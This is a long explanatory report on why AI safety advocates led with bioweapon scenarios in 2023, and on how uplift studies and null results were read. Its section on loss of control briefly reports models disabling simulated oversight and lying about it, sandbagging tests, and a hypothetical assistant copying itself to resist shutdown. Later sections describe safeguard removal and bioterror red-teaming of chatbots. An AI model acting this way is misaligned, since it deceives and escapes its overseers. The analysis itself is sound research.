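# Bioweapon and Cyberattack Scenarios in AI Safety Advocacy, and How Weak Evidence for Them Was Read

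## Misuse, loss of control and what an uplift study measures

Since 2023, researchers, company heads and campaigners worried about advanced artificial intelligence have urged governments to act. They often warned legislators that an AI system might help someone with little training make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Some of them were more afraid that humans would lose control of AI systems. Researchers have since tested part of the warning about biological weapons, and in several experiments, AI gave people little help or no measurable help.

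That history raises the questions of whether advocates put weapons first because weapons scenarios are persuasive, and whether their critics then treated the weak results as a reason to dismiss loss of control as well. Answering either question requires defining some terms, because fears of misuse and of loss of control rest on different evidence, and the experiments directly address only misuse.

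### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse risk is the risk that people use an AI system to do harm. Misuse ranges in severity from a fraudster having a chatbot write a convincing fake letter from your bank to someone using one to plan a weapon. In both cases the chatbot does what its user asks.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Suppose a firm trains a customer-service assistant to close as many complaints as possible, and the assistant learns to mark complaints closed without solving them. Neither the firm nor its customers wanted this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes a laboratory example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

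Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. In a small case, a firm might try to switch off an AI assistant that was working against it, and discover that the assistant had copied itself to other machines and changed the passwords. The cases that alarm people are much larger. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, described loss of control as the possibility that AI agents "could autonomously work to disempower humans", and listed it separately from chemical and biological weapons.

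A misaligned system can still be under human control, as in the first example, where the firm can retrain its assistant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control would require a system that is able to undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and is in a setting that gives it the opportunity. The most common worry is that misalignment would produce this tendency, though a person could also instruct a system to behave that way. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in the relevant areas.

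Misuse and loss of control differ most clearly in who intends harm. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort risks this way because stopping a malicious person requires different defences from stopping a malicious AI system. In misuse, the user is the adversary. The paper places active loss of control under misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, though every human involved may mean well.

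The evidence differs too. Karnofsky wrote that to judge the weapons risk, one would want to know which steps of production AI can improve, for which kinds of people, and by how much. Records of past attacks help with judging the hacking risk because there are a great many of them, but they hardly help with biology. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, put the number of bioattacks at "less than a couple dozen throughout all of history" in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* With so few cases, judgments about the biological risk have to rely more on experiments.

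Researchers studying loss of control examine what models do when their instructions, their training and human oversight conflict. How well a beginner performs with a chatbot's help is mostly irrelevant to this question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory settings in which models have switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about doing so, and have scored lower than usual on tests after encountering information that high scores would lead to restrictions. Some of the set-ups are contrived, which weakens this evidence. In one, the researchers told the model to reach its goal "at all costs".

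Policies against misuse aim to keep dangerous help from people who would abuse it. Developers can train models to refuse, watch for suspicious accounts, admit only vetted users and guard a model's trained parameters against theft. Governments can require synthetic DNA suppliers to screen their orders, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI. Against misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose better oversight during training, and then monitoring and access limits that treat the finished system as an untrusted insider. Some tools serve both purposes, but the two aims can conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably follows instructions will also follow a terrorist's. A legislator who has heard about only one of the risks may therefore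 back measures that do nothing about the other or make it worse.

Misuse and loss of control overlap. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own parameters, and skill at breaking into computers would be equally useful to a human thief and an uncontrolled AI. So a finding about what AI can do may be somewhat relevant to both risks. How far a weak result about misuse should lower anyone's estimate of loss of control is a question of probability, which is easier to settle after the cases have been laid out.

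### How an uplift study works

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources, usually the internet alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents that usage varies: researchers at the RAND Corporation count any gain in human performance, the British government's AI institute uses the word for harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another. The word also implies a gain, though some "uplift studies" find none.

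A hypothetical study tests whether a chatbot helps beginners mend a radio. The researchers recruit 40 people who have never mended one and randomly assign 20 to use the chatbot and the internet. The other 20, the control group, use the internet alone. Everyone gets the same broken radio, the same afternoon to mend it and the same pay. An examiner who doesn't know who was in which group scores the radios, and the researchers compare the two groups' success rates. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in patience, dexterity and everything else that matters, so a large difference in success rates probably comes from the chatbot.

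Each step is harder when the subject is weapons. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running such studies. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they use students or professionals, whose motives differ from an attacker's. Participants in the control group may cheat because they can easily open a chatbot, whereas patients given a placebo in a drug trial can seldom obtain the drug. Search engines now include AI, which blurs the comparison even when everyone follows the rules. The company that supplies the model may also change it during the study.

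The task is also a substitute. Researchers can't ask anyone to make a weapon, because of law, treaties and ordinary caution, so they set harmless tasks that require similar skills, as in a laboratory trial with 153 novices run in summer 2025 and published in 2026. Nobody can be sure how good a substitute these tasks are. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted people who had run uplift studies. Many thought tasks done purely on paper or screen were a highly dubious substitute for a real attack. Several said that results depend heavily on participants' experience with AI, and many had seen participants use it less than the researchers expected.

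Not all results have been weak, and the kind of task may explain part of the disagreement among them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study in which novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with the internet alone. This is a large effect on solving problems at a computer, but the same novices could still make no progress in a laboratory.

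### What a null result does and does not show

Suppose that in the radio study 4 of the 20 people in the control group succeed, and 8 of the 20 people with the chatbot do. The success rate has doubled, from 20 to 40 per cent. But if the chatbot made no difference, luck in the coin-tossing would still produce a gap at least that wide about three times in ten. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if chance would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty. The radio study therefore has a null result, meaning no statistically significant difference.

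A null result does not show that there is no difference, as *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, so it can provide evidence against that assumption but can never confirm it. To argue that an effect is absent, researchers have to decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, then show that the data rule out anything larger. If the smallest difference that matters is 10 percentage points, the radio data can't establish whether the chatbot makes a difference that large. They are compatible with a chatbot that makes people about 3 points worse and with one that makes them about 43 points better (an approximate 90 per cent confidence interval).

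If each group had 1,000 people, with 200 successes without the chatbot and 210 with it, the result would also be null. But the range would run from about 2 percentage points worse to 4 better, and a sceptic could fairly say that the chatbot made no useful difference.

The two studies differ in statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the chatbot doubles success from 20 to 40 per cent, a study with 20 people in each group will reach significance only about one time in four. Researchers commonly aim for four times in five, which here would take about 80 people in each group. Real uplift studies are often smaller than that. Among the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median had 110 participants and only three had more than 1,000. A study that split 110 people evenly would miss this doubling more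 than a third of the time. Studies are this small mostly because long, heavily supervised experiments are expensive. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to state what their study has the power to show. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter significance threshold of one in 200 for new claims about AI, which guards against false alarms but produces more null results at any given study size.

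People with scientific training often misread non-significant results. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles from ten journals that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that between 76 and 85 per cent of such articles treated the finding as a sign that no effect existed, and that only 4 to 8 per cent openly raised the possibility of a real effect that the study had failed to find. A critic of AI safety advocates who turns "no significant difference" into "AI doesn't help" has made a mistake that is common in published psychology, so we can't infer the critic's motive from the mistake alone.

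Even a large, careful study covers only one set of models, one sort of participant and one task. One of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to a weapon does not rule out uplift on routes nobody studied. The same person complained that people confuse how well users do with AI today with how well they would do after a few years of practice with a model already on the market. Safety decisions often depend on that later performance, but an experiment measures only what users can do now.

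### Two claims and three readings

The first claim to test is that advocates led with weapons scenarios because those scenarios are persuasive. If an advocate told a committee about weapons but feared something else more, that would fit the claim but not prove it. The advocate may have thought misuse would arrive sooner, found it easier to demonstrate, or been answering a senator's question. The best evidence is an advocate's own account of why they led with weapons.

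The second claim is that critics later treated the weak results as a reason to doubt warnings about loss of control. This is a hypothesis, and supporting it would require dated statements from named critics. It is easy to believe without them because it makes a neat story of a tactic that backfired.

People can read a weak uplift result in three ways. On the *narrow reading*, it is evidence only about misuse: "Those beginners did no better with a chatbot, so I worry less about chatbots and bioweapons." The speaker may be relying too heavily on a small study, but the conclusion is about the risk it tested. On the *credibility reading*, the result is evidence that the advocates are unreliable: "They said chatbots would help people make bioweapons, they were wrong, and I'll discount whatever they warn me about next." That can be quite reasonable if the advocates did predict what failed to happen,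 and much less so if they were talking about future models or a mere possibility. It affects the speaker's view of loss of control only indirectly, by reducing trust in the people who warn about it. On the *full reading*, the result is evidence against loss of control itself: "The bioweapon study found little, so we aren't going to lose control of AI either."

The cases below are sorted by these readings. A case counts as the full reading only if the speaker connects the weak result to loss of control or misalignment in their own words, because many people doubt both dangers for unrelated reasons. A critic who calls the bioweapon evidence thin and separately calls talk of runaway AI silly has not made that connection. If a search found nobody who made it, the case is recorded as having no such statement.

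## Briefing Washington in 2023

Three people who briefed American officials on AI in 2023 have given some explanation of their choices. Akash Wasil worked for a non-profit that warns about AI risk, Dario Amodei ran the AI company Anthropic, and Rocco Casagrande was a biosecurity specialist Anthropic had hired.

### The meetings with congressional staff

In May and June 2023 Wasil, then at the Center for AI Safety, had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers. He described the meetings later that year in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong in which he posted as Orpheus and answered questions from a user called hath.

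Wasil had done little policy work. The centre was preparing a reply to a government consultation on AI accountability, and he wanted to know how congressional offices would react to its ideas. He first consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Most had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and one fairly prominent person told him not to go.

In a typical meeting he said that he was working on global security risks from advanced AI, outlined his ideas for regulation and took questions. Once the Center for AI Safety had published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which he had helped to draft, he cited that too. Staffers often asked about extinction, deepfakes and how to regulate without losing to China. Many wanted to see draft legislation for the licensing scheme he had in mind. One of the centre's arguments for licensing developers of the most advanced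 systems didn't depend on bioweapons. Licences could reduce the pressure on companies to race ahead, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #12*.

Wasil openly included loss of control in a longer list of threats, but it was "rarely the main thing I was trying to convey". He treated superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and AI that repeatedly improves itself the same way. He wrote that he would probably stress all three more if he were doing it again.

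The staffers seemed more open-minded than he had expected. He had not known whether they would laugh at extinction as science fiction, but many found it easy to believe that AI could threaten global security, and some said they already worried about "SkyNet-like AIs", after the machine network in the *Terminator* films. Their concern rarely led to action. A common response was relief that somebody else was working on the problem. About one office in ten was thinking of introducing legislation or playing a central part in someone else's, and he counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help.

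This evidence is encouraging for anyone who wants to talk about loss of control, but it is weak. As Wasil pointed out, staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and would not have told him he had wasted their time. They were also responding to a security pitch in which loss of control was one item among several, and nobody knows how they would have responded if he had opened with it.

His remarks about the people around him bear more directly on motive. He distinguished advocacy that mainly says what the advocate believes from advocacy that mainly conveys "a set of beliefs that will land well with your audience". He found that the culture among people working on AI safety policy discouraged him and his peers from being direct. He granted that some of them would lose influence in Washington if they were fully direct, but the strength of the discouragement surprised him, and he thought it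 had slowed new policy work considerably.

That supports part of the persuasion hypothesis. A participant reports that his colleagues felt pressure to say what would be well received, and in his own meetings he played down the threats he later wished he had stressed. But he does not name a person or organisation that applied the pressure, or say that anyone told him to talk about weapons instead.

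In a later review of the dialogue, Wasil gave a practical reason for explaining misalignment. He thought Washington usually responds to a dangerous new technology by trying to make sure the United States develops it before its adversaries do. In his view, this response fails for AI mainly because of misalignment, since a country that wins the race may still be unable to control what it has built. A staffer who has heard only that AI threatens national security could reasonably conclude that America should go faster.

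### Amodei's forecast to the Senate

On 25 July 2023 Amodei testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he sorted AI's risks by when he expected them. Short-term risks, such as bias, breaches of privacy and misinformation, were already present or about to be. Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when AI systems might be good enough at science and engineering that people could misuse them to cause large-scale destruction, especially with biology. Long-term risks would come from increasingly autonomous systems, and at the extreme a powerful system might threaten humanity.

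He then told the senators why he would focus on medium-term risks. He said long-term risks were "at least potentially real", but "hard to approach from a policy perspective" because they were abstract and distant. It might be best, he said, to approach them indirectly, by dealing with nearer risks that would "serve as practice for them". According to *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing, he gave a shorter reason in his spoken remarks, calling the medium-term risks "an alarming combination of imminence and severity".

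Of the three men, Amodei explained most clearly, in writing, why he put biology first. He based the choice partly on timing and partly on what legislators could act on. The second reason is close to a judgment about persuasion, but he gave it openly, in a document addressed to the people he was trying to persuade. He recommended compulsory safety tests for new models, with biological and other national security risks as the top priority, and suggested that the tests could also measure whether autonomous systems could escape control.

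The forecast rested on six months of work by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts on whether AI systems could supply the specialised knowledge needed for the harder steps in making a biological weapon. The systems of 2023 could do so for some steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that there was a substantial risk that AI would fill in "all the missing pieces" within two to three years, greatly widening the range of people able to carry out a large attack. In writing, he added the condition "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He left this out when he spoke, so senators who only listened heard a starker forecast. He described the research only in outline, offered senators a private briefing, and reported no control group.

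Amodei's two-to-three-year forecast period ended in July 2026. That April, The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reported that most experts still thought a major biological catastrophe unlikely. None had happened. This does not refute Amodei, because he had forecast an ability rather than an attack. He was largely right about AI's knowledge. In one study the newspaper cited, ChatGPT outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory work. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who reviewed chatbot conversations for the newspaper, thought some of them could help skilled biologists refine a plan.

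The forecast looks too strong as a claim about beginners. The New York Times also reported research in which chatbots helped novices learn certain laboratory skills but were not particularly helpful across the range of complex tasks involved in making a virus. Evidently, beginners need more than answers to hard questions. The forecast is harder to judge because it described what would happen without guardrails, and Anthropic and its competitors trained their models to refuse many such requests. But those guardrails are far from complete, and the newspaper's reporters got around ChatGPT's with a standard technique.

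Amodei has not withdrawn the warning. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's risks in general, he wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (Amodei, 2026). He was still describing a danger not yet reached, which is a more cautious position than the one he took in his spoken Senate testimony.

### What the senators heard about loss of control

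The same hearing is evidence against the view that advocates kept loss of control away from legislators. Bengio raised the "loss of control of superhuman AIs" in his opening statement and asked for research on defences against rogue systems. Russell said that most of his work over the previous decade had been on how people could keep power over entities more powerful than themselves. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for regulation, praised the witnesses and senators in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) for discussing existential risk in substance. That October the Center asked a federal advisory committee for a licensing system covering risks "both from weaponization and misalignment".

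The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, also didn't need the threat of weapons to take AI seriously. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing that the people he talked to were riveted by the "science fiction image of an intelligence device out of control". Later he combined the dangers of weapons and uncontrolled AI. He said the witnesses had described superhuman AI in terms of viruses and toxic chemicals, but the phrase made him think of a system that could "on its own, develop a pandemic virus". This scenario required no human attacker, unlike the one in Amodei's testimony, where a person makes the virus with AI's help.

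In his reply, Amodei again separated the two kinds of risk, but only by date. He said the biological risks were likely in two to three years, and the risks from truly autonomous models were further off but "might not be a whole lot more than that". This is an important qualification to his written testimony, where he had called the long-term risks distant. If he expected autonomous systems soon after 2026, the nearness of the biological risks was a weaker reason to concentrate on them than it first appears.

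Blumenthal's confusion had some basis in how specialists talked. In its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, submitted to the White House science office, the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI wrote that future models might be able to develop new biological weapons, an ability that malicious people could misuse or that could be "used inadvertently by the system itself". An advocate who thinks this way uses a bioweapon as an example of what a dangerous system could do, with or without a person directing it. A listener who remembers only the example may take an experiment with novices and chatbots as a test of the whole argument.

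### Casagrande's box

White House officials had seen a more theatrical version of the biological warning three months before the hearing. In April 2023 Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube to the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, beside the West Wing. According to Bloomberg's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly. He told the officials that a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

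Anthropic had hired Casagrande to test its chatbot, Claude. His team of scientists spent more than 150 hours posing as a bioterrorist, and the results frightened him, the reporter Riley Griffin said in Bloomberg's podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024). Casagrande called the box a stunt. He wanted officials to understand that a chatbot could tell a user both what to obtain and what to do with it, and that some sellers of synthetic DNA checked their customers less carefully than others.

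The accounts differ on where the box's contents came from. Bloomberg's reporters connected the box with the tests of Claude. The New York Times reported that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, got the instructions from ChatGPT and packed the box, and that a colleague took it to the White House. If both accounts describe the same box, Casagrande carried what Esvelt had prepared. In either case, people with advanced training had asked the questions and judged the answers. The box showed that experts could get a plausible shopping list from a chatbot and buy the items on it, though nobody had assembled them. It could not show that a novice would have managed the same, or that the experts would have done worse with a search engine.

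Casagrande was more careful in writing. In December 2023 he took part in a Senate forum on AI risk and submitted the *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023). His team had asked the models several dozen questions, each at least ten times. The models often made mistakes, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. Versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier did significantly worse. He concluded that a study in 2022 would probably have found little risk, and that models able to give real help might be available by 2024. Amodei's extrapolation appears to be based partly on this work.

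He also said the tests did not determine whether the information was enough to enable an attack, or whether a chatbot was a better source than the internet or a library. The only controlled comparison he could report was a small, preliminary trial with the RAND Corporation, and he called the lack of a sufficiently large one a major shortcoming. He hoped companies would build safety into their chatbots "before they can truly aid an adversary". That wording places the danger in the future, but a box of test tubes on a table suggests it is already here. Three years later, a RAND commentary still described the prop as a powerful message about how rapidly AI had "collapsed the barriers" to making such weapons.

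Griffin's reporting suggested that these early briefings began a large effort across the government to rethink biological risk. In late 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris said that people often call AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-made bioweapons "the existential threats of AI". Many researchers who use that phrase have loss of control in mind, which Harris did not mention in the passage that Bloomberg broadcast.

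### Why weapons came first

Amodei said that biological misuse was nearer and easier for policymakers to deal with, and Wasil described social pressure against being direct. Casagrande, whose profession was biological weapons, never suggested that he feared something else more. He wrote that the models' abilities had left him "surprised and dismayed".

Others have suggested less flattering motives. When Anthropic restricted a new model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that whenever the company frightens people one has to ask "Is this a tactic?", Fortune (2026) reported. He added that people should take this particular warning seriously. Press reports in late 2023 on the networks that fund AI advocates prompted other suspicions. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who shares the advocates' fear of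 extinction, later criticised them for not leading with it. Sacks was asking whether a company exaggerates danger, perhaps for commercial gain, while Soares was complaining that advocates understate the danger they believe in, so evidence for one charge is not evidence for the other. Neither man's opinion establishes what Amodei or Wasil was thinking in 2023.

One possible explanation, that biological threats were already familiar to security officials, has good circumstantial support. The American government had planned for biological attacks for decades and had just been through a pandemic. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had raised similar concerns with the Senate in March 2023, as Amodei noted in his testimony. Officials had colleagues, budgets and rules for biological threats, but none for an AI system that resists correction. Some of that audience has since gone, as the Trump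 administration closed the National Security Council's health security unit and removed the entire staff of the White House pandemic office, though it revived that office in 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The three probably also chose biology because it was easy to test, though none of them gave that as a reason. Casagrande could write questions with known answers and count how many a model got right. Amodei told the senators that without ways to measure risk, regulation would be a rubber stamp, and biology was the area where his company had measurements. But he also wrote that Anthropic had developed tests for early signs of the long-term risks, so an advocate who wanted to talk about loss of control in July 2023 would have had some evidence, though it was less extensive and less vivid than the evidence on biology.

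There is a strong case that Amodei sincerely worried about biology. He repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay, when by his own account politicians were more interested in AI's opportunities than in its risks and the warning had become less welcome. "Biology is by far the area I'm most worried about," he wrote. The New York Times took this to mean that biology outweighed every other risk he had discussed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted the line as part of a passage on terrorism, just after a remark about how well educated many terrorists are. In that context, he may have been comparing biology only with other kinds of attack, not with loss of control.

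His other appearances in 2023 don't settle the question either. In August he gave a long interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to its timed headings, about five and a half minutes were on bioterrorism and about 35 on alignment, the work of preventing misalignment. An interviewer chooses many of the questions, and alignment takes longer to explain, but the contrast with his emphasis in the Senate is still large. It also fits what Amodei had told the senators, that he thought the long-term problem was real but a poor subject for legislation. By his own account, then, his choice of emphasis was partly strategic. Nothing he said suggests that he thought the biological danger was less serious than he made it sound.

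## The dispute over open models in late 2023

By the autumn of 2023, people were also citing Amodei's forecast in the dispute over open models. In July, Meta had released Llama 2, a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone could download, and governments were deciding how freely companies could keep releasing models this way. President Biden's October executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open-weight models. European negotiators were arguing over how much of the AI Act should apply to them. Those who wanted limits relied heavily on the danger of bioweapons, and a critic soon checked the sources they cited.

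### Why open weights raised the question of bioweapons

The usual defences against misuse, such as training a model to refuse and watching for suspicious accounts, depend on the company keeping the model on its own servers. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a policy paper led by the Centre for the Governance of AI, explained why these defences fail once the weights are public. Anyone with the technical background can run the model without its filters, or train it further until it stops refusing. The developer can't see what people do with their copies, make them install a safer version or take the model back.

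The case for keeping a model private therefore depends on whether it can provide information dangerous enough to justify doing so, much more than on how well it refuses requests when it is released. Few people would forbid a useful technology because it helps fraudsters write better letters, but a pandemic started by one person would do far more harm, and vaccines arrive long after the virus does. Seger and colleagues added that publishing ordinary software tends to help defenders, because bugs are easy to find and fix, but they tentatively thought that publishing advanced AI would tend to help attackers.

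Their case relied less on loss of control. They named biological weapons and cyberattacks first among the dangerous abilities, and described models that evade monitoring or smuggle out their own weights as "more speculative". Loss of control is also a less clear reason to oppose open models. A later essay, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, accepts that releasing sufficiently capable models has large downsides, but argues that it also reduces the risk of an AI takeover, because outside researchers can study the models freely and the public learns what AI can do. An advocate who feared loss of control most therefore had a reason other than persuasion to talk about bioweapons in this debate, since misuse was the risk that open weights most clearly increased.

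### The October experiment

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) tried to show the danger directly in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* Most of them worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The senior author was Kevin Esvelt, the genetic engineer who, according to The New York Times, packed the box of test tubes shown at the White House.

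The researchers recruited 17 people, whose knowledge of biology ranged from none to graduate study, and asked them to play terrorists trying to obtain a dangerous virus. Each participant questioned two versions of the largest Llama 2 model, one with Meta's safeguards and one with extra training that made it answer anything. Participants could also search the web, and had between one and three hours. Afterwards, the researchers compared the chat logs with a private checklist of the information an attacker would need.

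The participants were told to state malicious intentions in every question. Existing safeguards were easy to fool with an innocent-sounding request, so the researchers used this instruction to imitate a future model whose safeguards work. Eleven of the 17 participants followed it closely. The safeguarded version almost always refused them, while the altered one nearly always tried to help, often after a remark about ethics. All but one participant found the altered version much more useful.

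No participant obtained enough information to get the virus, though one came very close. The model invented facts and references, which wasted a good deal of time. When participants missed a checklist item, the researchers questioned the altered model themselves and found that it could supply the answer. They reported that it could guide a user along the easiest route in half an hour, provided the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes, which requires knowing quite a lot of biology already.

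Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were. They proposed that developers who publish their weights, or fail to keep them secure, should be liable for any resulting catastrophe and be required to insure against it.

The experiment supports the claim about safeguards well. Meta spent roughly $5 million on computing to train the model, by the researchers' estimate, and removing its safeguards cost about $200. But the study could not measure uplift, because it had no control group using the internet alone. It compared a model that refuses to answer with one that doesn't, so the second was almost bound to seem more helpful. Even a control group would not have shown uplift in completing the task, because nobody completed it with AI and people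 without AI couldn't have done worse. The researchers would have had to compare partial progress on the checklist, and with 17 people split into two groups, they could have detected only a very large difference.

Jeff Kaufman, who worked at SecureBio with some of the paper's authors, made a similar criticism on 1 November in a personal blog post, *Public Weights?* (2023). He thought it was unclear which of two claims the paper was making. The first was that anyone can strip the safeguards from a public model, which he thought the paper demonstrated pretty well. The second was that stripped models could already help people cause a pandemic, and he wanted a comparison group without AI to test that. He guessed that such a group would do quite a bit worse, though a prediction market he cited put the chance of that at only 17 per cent.

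Kaufman also mentioned that in 2017 he had asked for examples of risk from AI and hadn't much liked any of them. Now a chatbot that walks someone through creating a pandemic seemed "pretty plausible" to him. He worked in biosecurity, so he wasn't a typical listener. Still, his remark suggests that some of the people who spread the scenario found it persuasive and weren't simply choosing it for an audience of politicians.

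### 1a3orn checks the citations

In early November 2023 a pseudonymous writer called 1a3orn published a long audit of the evidence on biological risk. Taking the paper by Seger and colleagues as a sample of the field, 1a3orn followed every citation on the subject that 1a3orn could find in it. The audit checked whether each source showed both that language models provide information people can't easily get elsewhere and that a lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. If the obstacle is instead materials, equipment or practical skill, a better source of information makes little difference.

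Several citations were background. Two described AI systems that plan chemistry experiments, but experts had built specialised tools into those systems, so the results showed little about what a beginner could do with a chatbot.

1a3orn traced other claims to the AI companies. Seger and colleagues had written that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could re-engineer known harmful compounds. 1a3orn checked OpenAI's documentation and found a weaker statement, about compounds whose details were publicly available online. Anthropic had published its conclusion that models without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work, but not the data behind it. This was the same research that Amodei described to the Senate. 1a3orn granted that Anthropic's conclusion was some evidence, but thought a judgment that nobody outside the company could check was too little to base a law on.

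That left two works that looked like research on whether chatbots increase the risk. One was an overview that called the dangers largely speculative and asked for careful experiments. The other, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training spent an hour finding out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and gave advice on obtaining them. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make viruses capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them. The exercise had no comparison group of students attempting the same task with a search engine.

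1a3orn found that this exercise was also cited in the overview and in publications by the Center for AI Safety and another group. 1a3orn called the effect of these repeated citations an "illusion of evidence". A reader who saw all the warnings might have taken them for independent findings, although many were based on the same uncontrolled, one-hour classroom exercise.

The audit is largely convincing about the citations, but its charge that the policy paper "vastly misrepresents" the evidence goes further than the paper's text supports. Seger and colleagues wrote that current models arguably fell below the threshold for the most extreme risks, and they repeated Anthropic's admission that the effect was "likely small today". When readers pointed out how much of the paper concerned future models, 1a3orn agreed that the audit should have paid more attention to the difference between current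 and future models. But 1a3orn also complained that the paper made factual claims about models indefinitely far off while recommending what to do soon. The complaint has some merit, because Seger and colleagues advised governments and developers to assume that the next generation of models could be dangerous and to put measures in place immediately.

1a3orn then discussed the funding from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and spends heavily on preventing catastrophes. The foundation had funded SecureBio, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for AI Safety, and it paid for the October experiment. 1a3orn offered two explanations. The foundation may have sincerely wanted to know the answer, but the experiments happened to lack control groups and policy writers then overstated the results.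 Or it may have wanted scientific-looking support for a ban on open models, and got it. 1a3orn added that the truth might lie in between.

The pattern of funding doesn't show which explanation is right. One reader replied that Open Philanthropy had also funded research arguing that AI contributes little to biological risk. Another, who had spent a year and a half at an organisation it funded, could recall only one project the foundation had asked for. Both replies count against commissioned propaganda, but they don't rule out a less deliberate bias, because a foundation that mostly supports people who already share its worries doesn't need to tell them what to find.

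1a3orn's main complaint was about biological risk, and that part is a narrow reading. But 1a3orn also wrote in the audit that the policy paper's other citations, which 1a3orn had not examined, were probably of similar quality, which is the credibility reading. 1a3orn did not extend the argument to loss of control. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an essay that appears to be by the same writer, warns that heavy regulation could make extinction more likely, which suggests that the writer had not dismissed the danger.

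### What the authors conceded

A co-author of the October paper replied to 1a3orn, without speaking for the whole team. The co-author agreed that a comparison with ordinary web search would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had discussed one beforehand and decided against it. The co-author also agreed that, without that comparison, the paper did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts, but thought its claim about future models still stood.

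By then the team had revised the paper. The new version, dated 1 November, added the word "future" to the title and the main conclusion. The researchers also responded to critics who suspected that the altered model's dangerous answers came from the virology papers they had trained it on. They reported that this training had made no appreciable difference, but 1a3orn reasonably objected that the revision contained no experiment to support this.

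The author accepted that the team could perhaps have made its argument about future models without testing a current one on 17 people. But the author explained that policy audiences often find it hard to see how a chatbot could help a non-expert, and that a paper reporting only that experts had tried the model themselves would have made the point less clearly. This is the statement in the dispute that bears most directly on whether persuasion shaped the advocacy, because by the author's own account, the team chose the form of the experiment partly for how policymakers would receive it. But the author was describing how to present a belief about bioweapons, and gave no sign of having put bioweapons forward in place of a greater fear.

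The claim about future models depends on what kind of help they give. The author compared a good language model to a cheap expert tutor, who is valuable more for explaining things and solving problems than for knowing secrets. The author asked whether sceptics would bet that such models will have almost no effect on biological research in the next three to ten years, and argued that if the models help honest biologists, they should help dishonest ones too.

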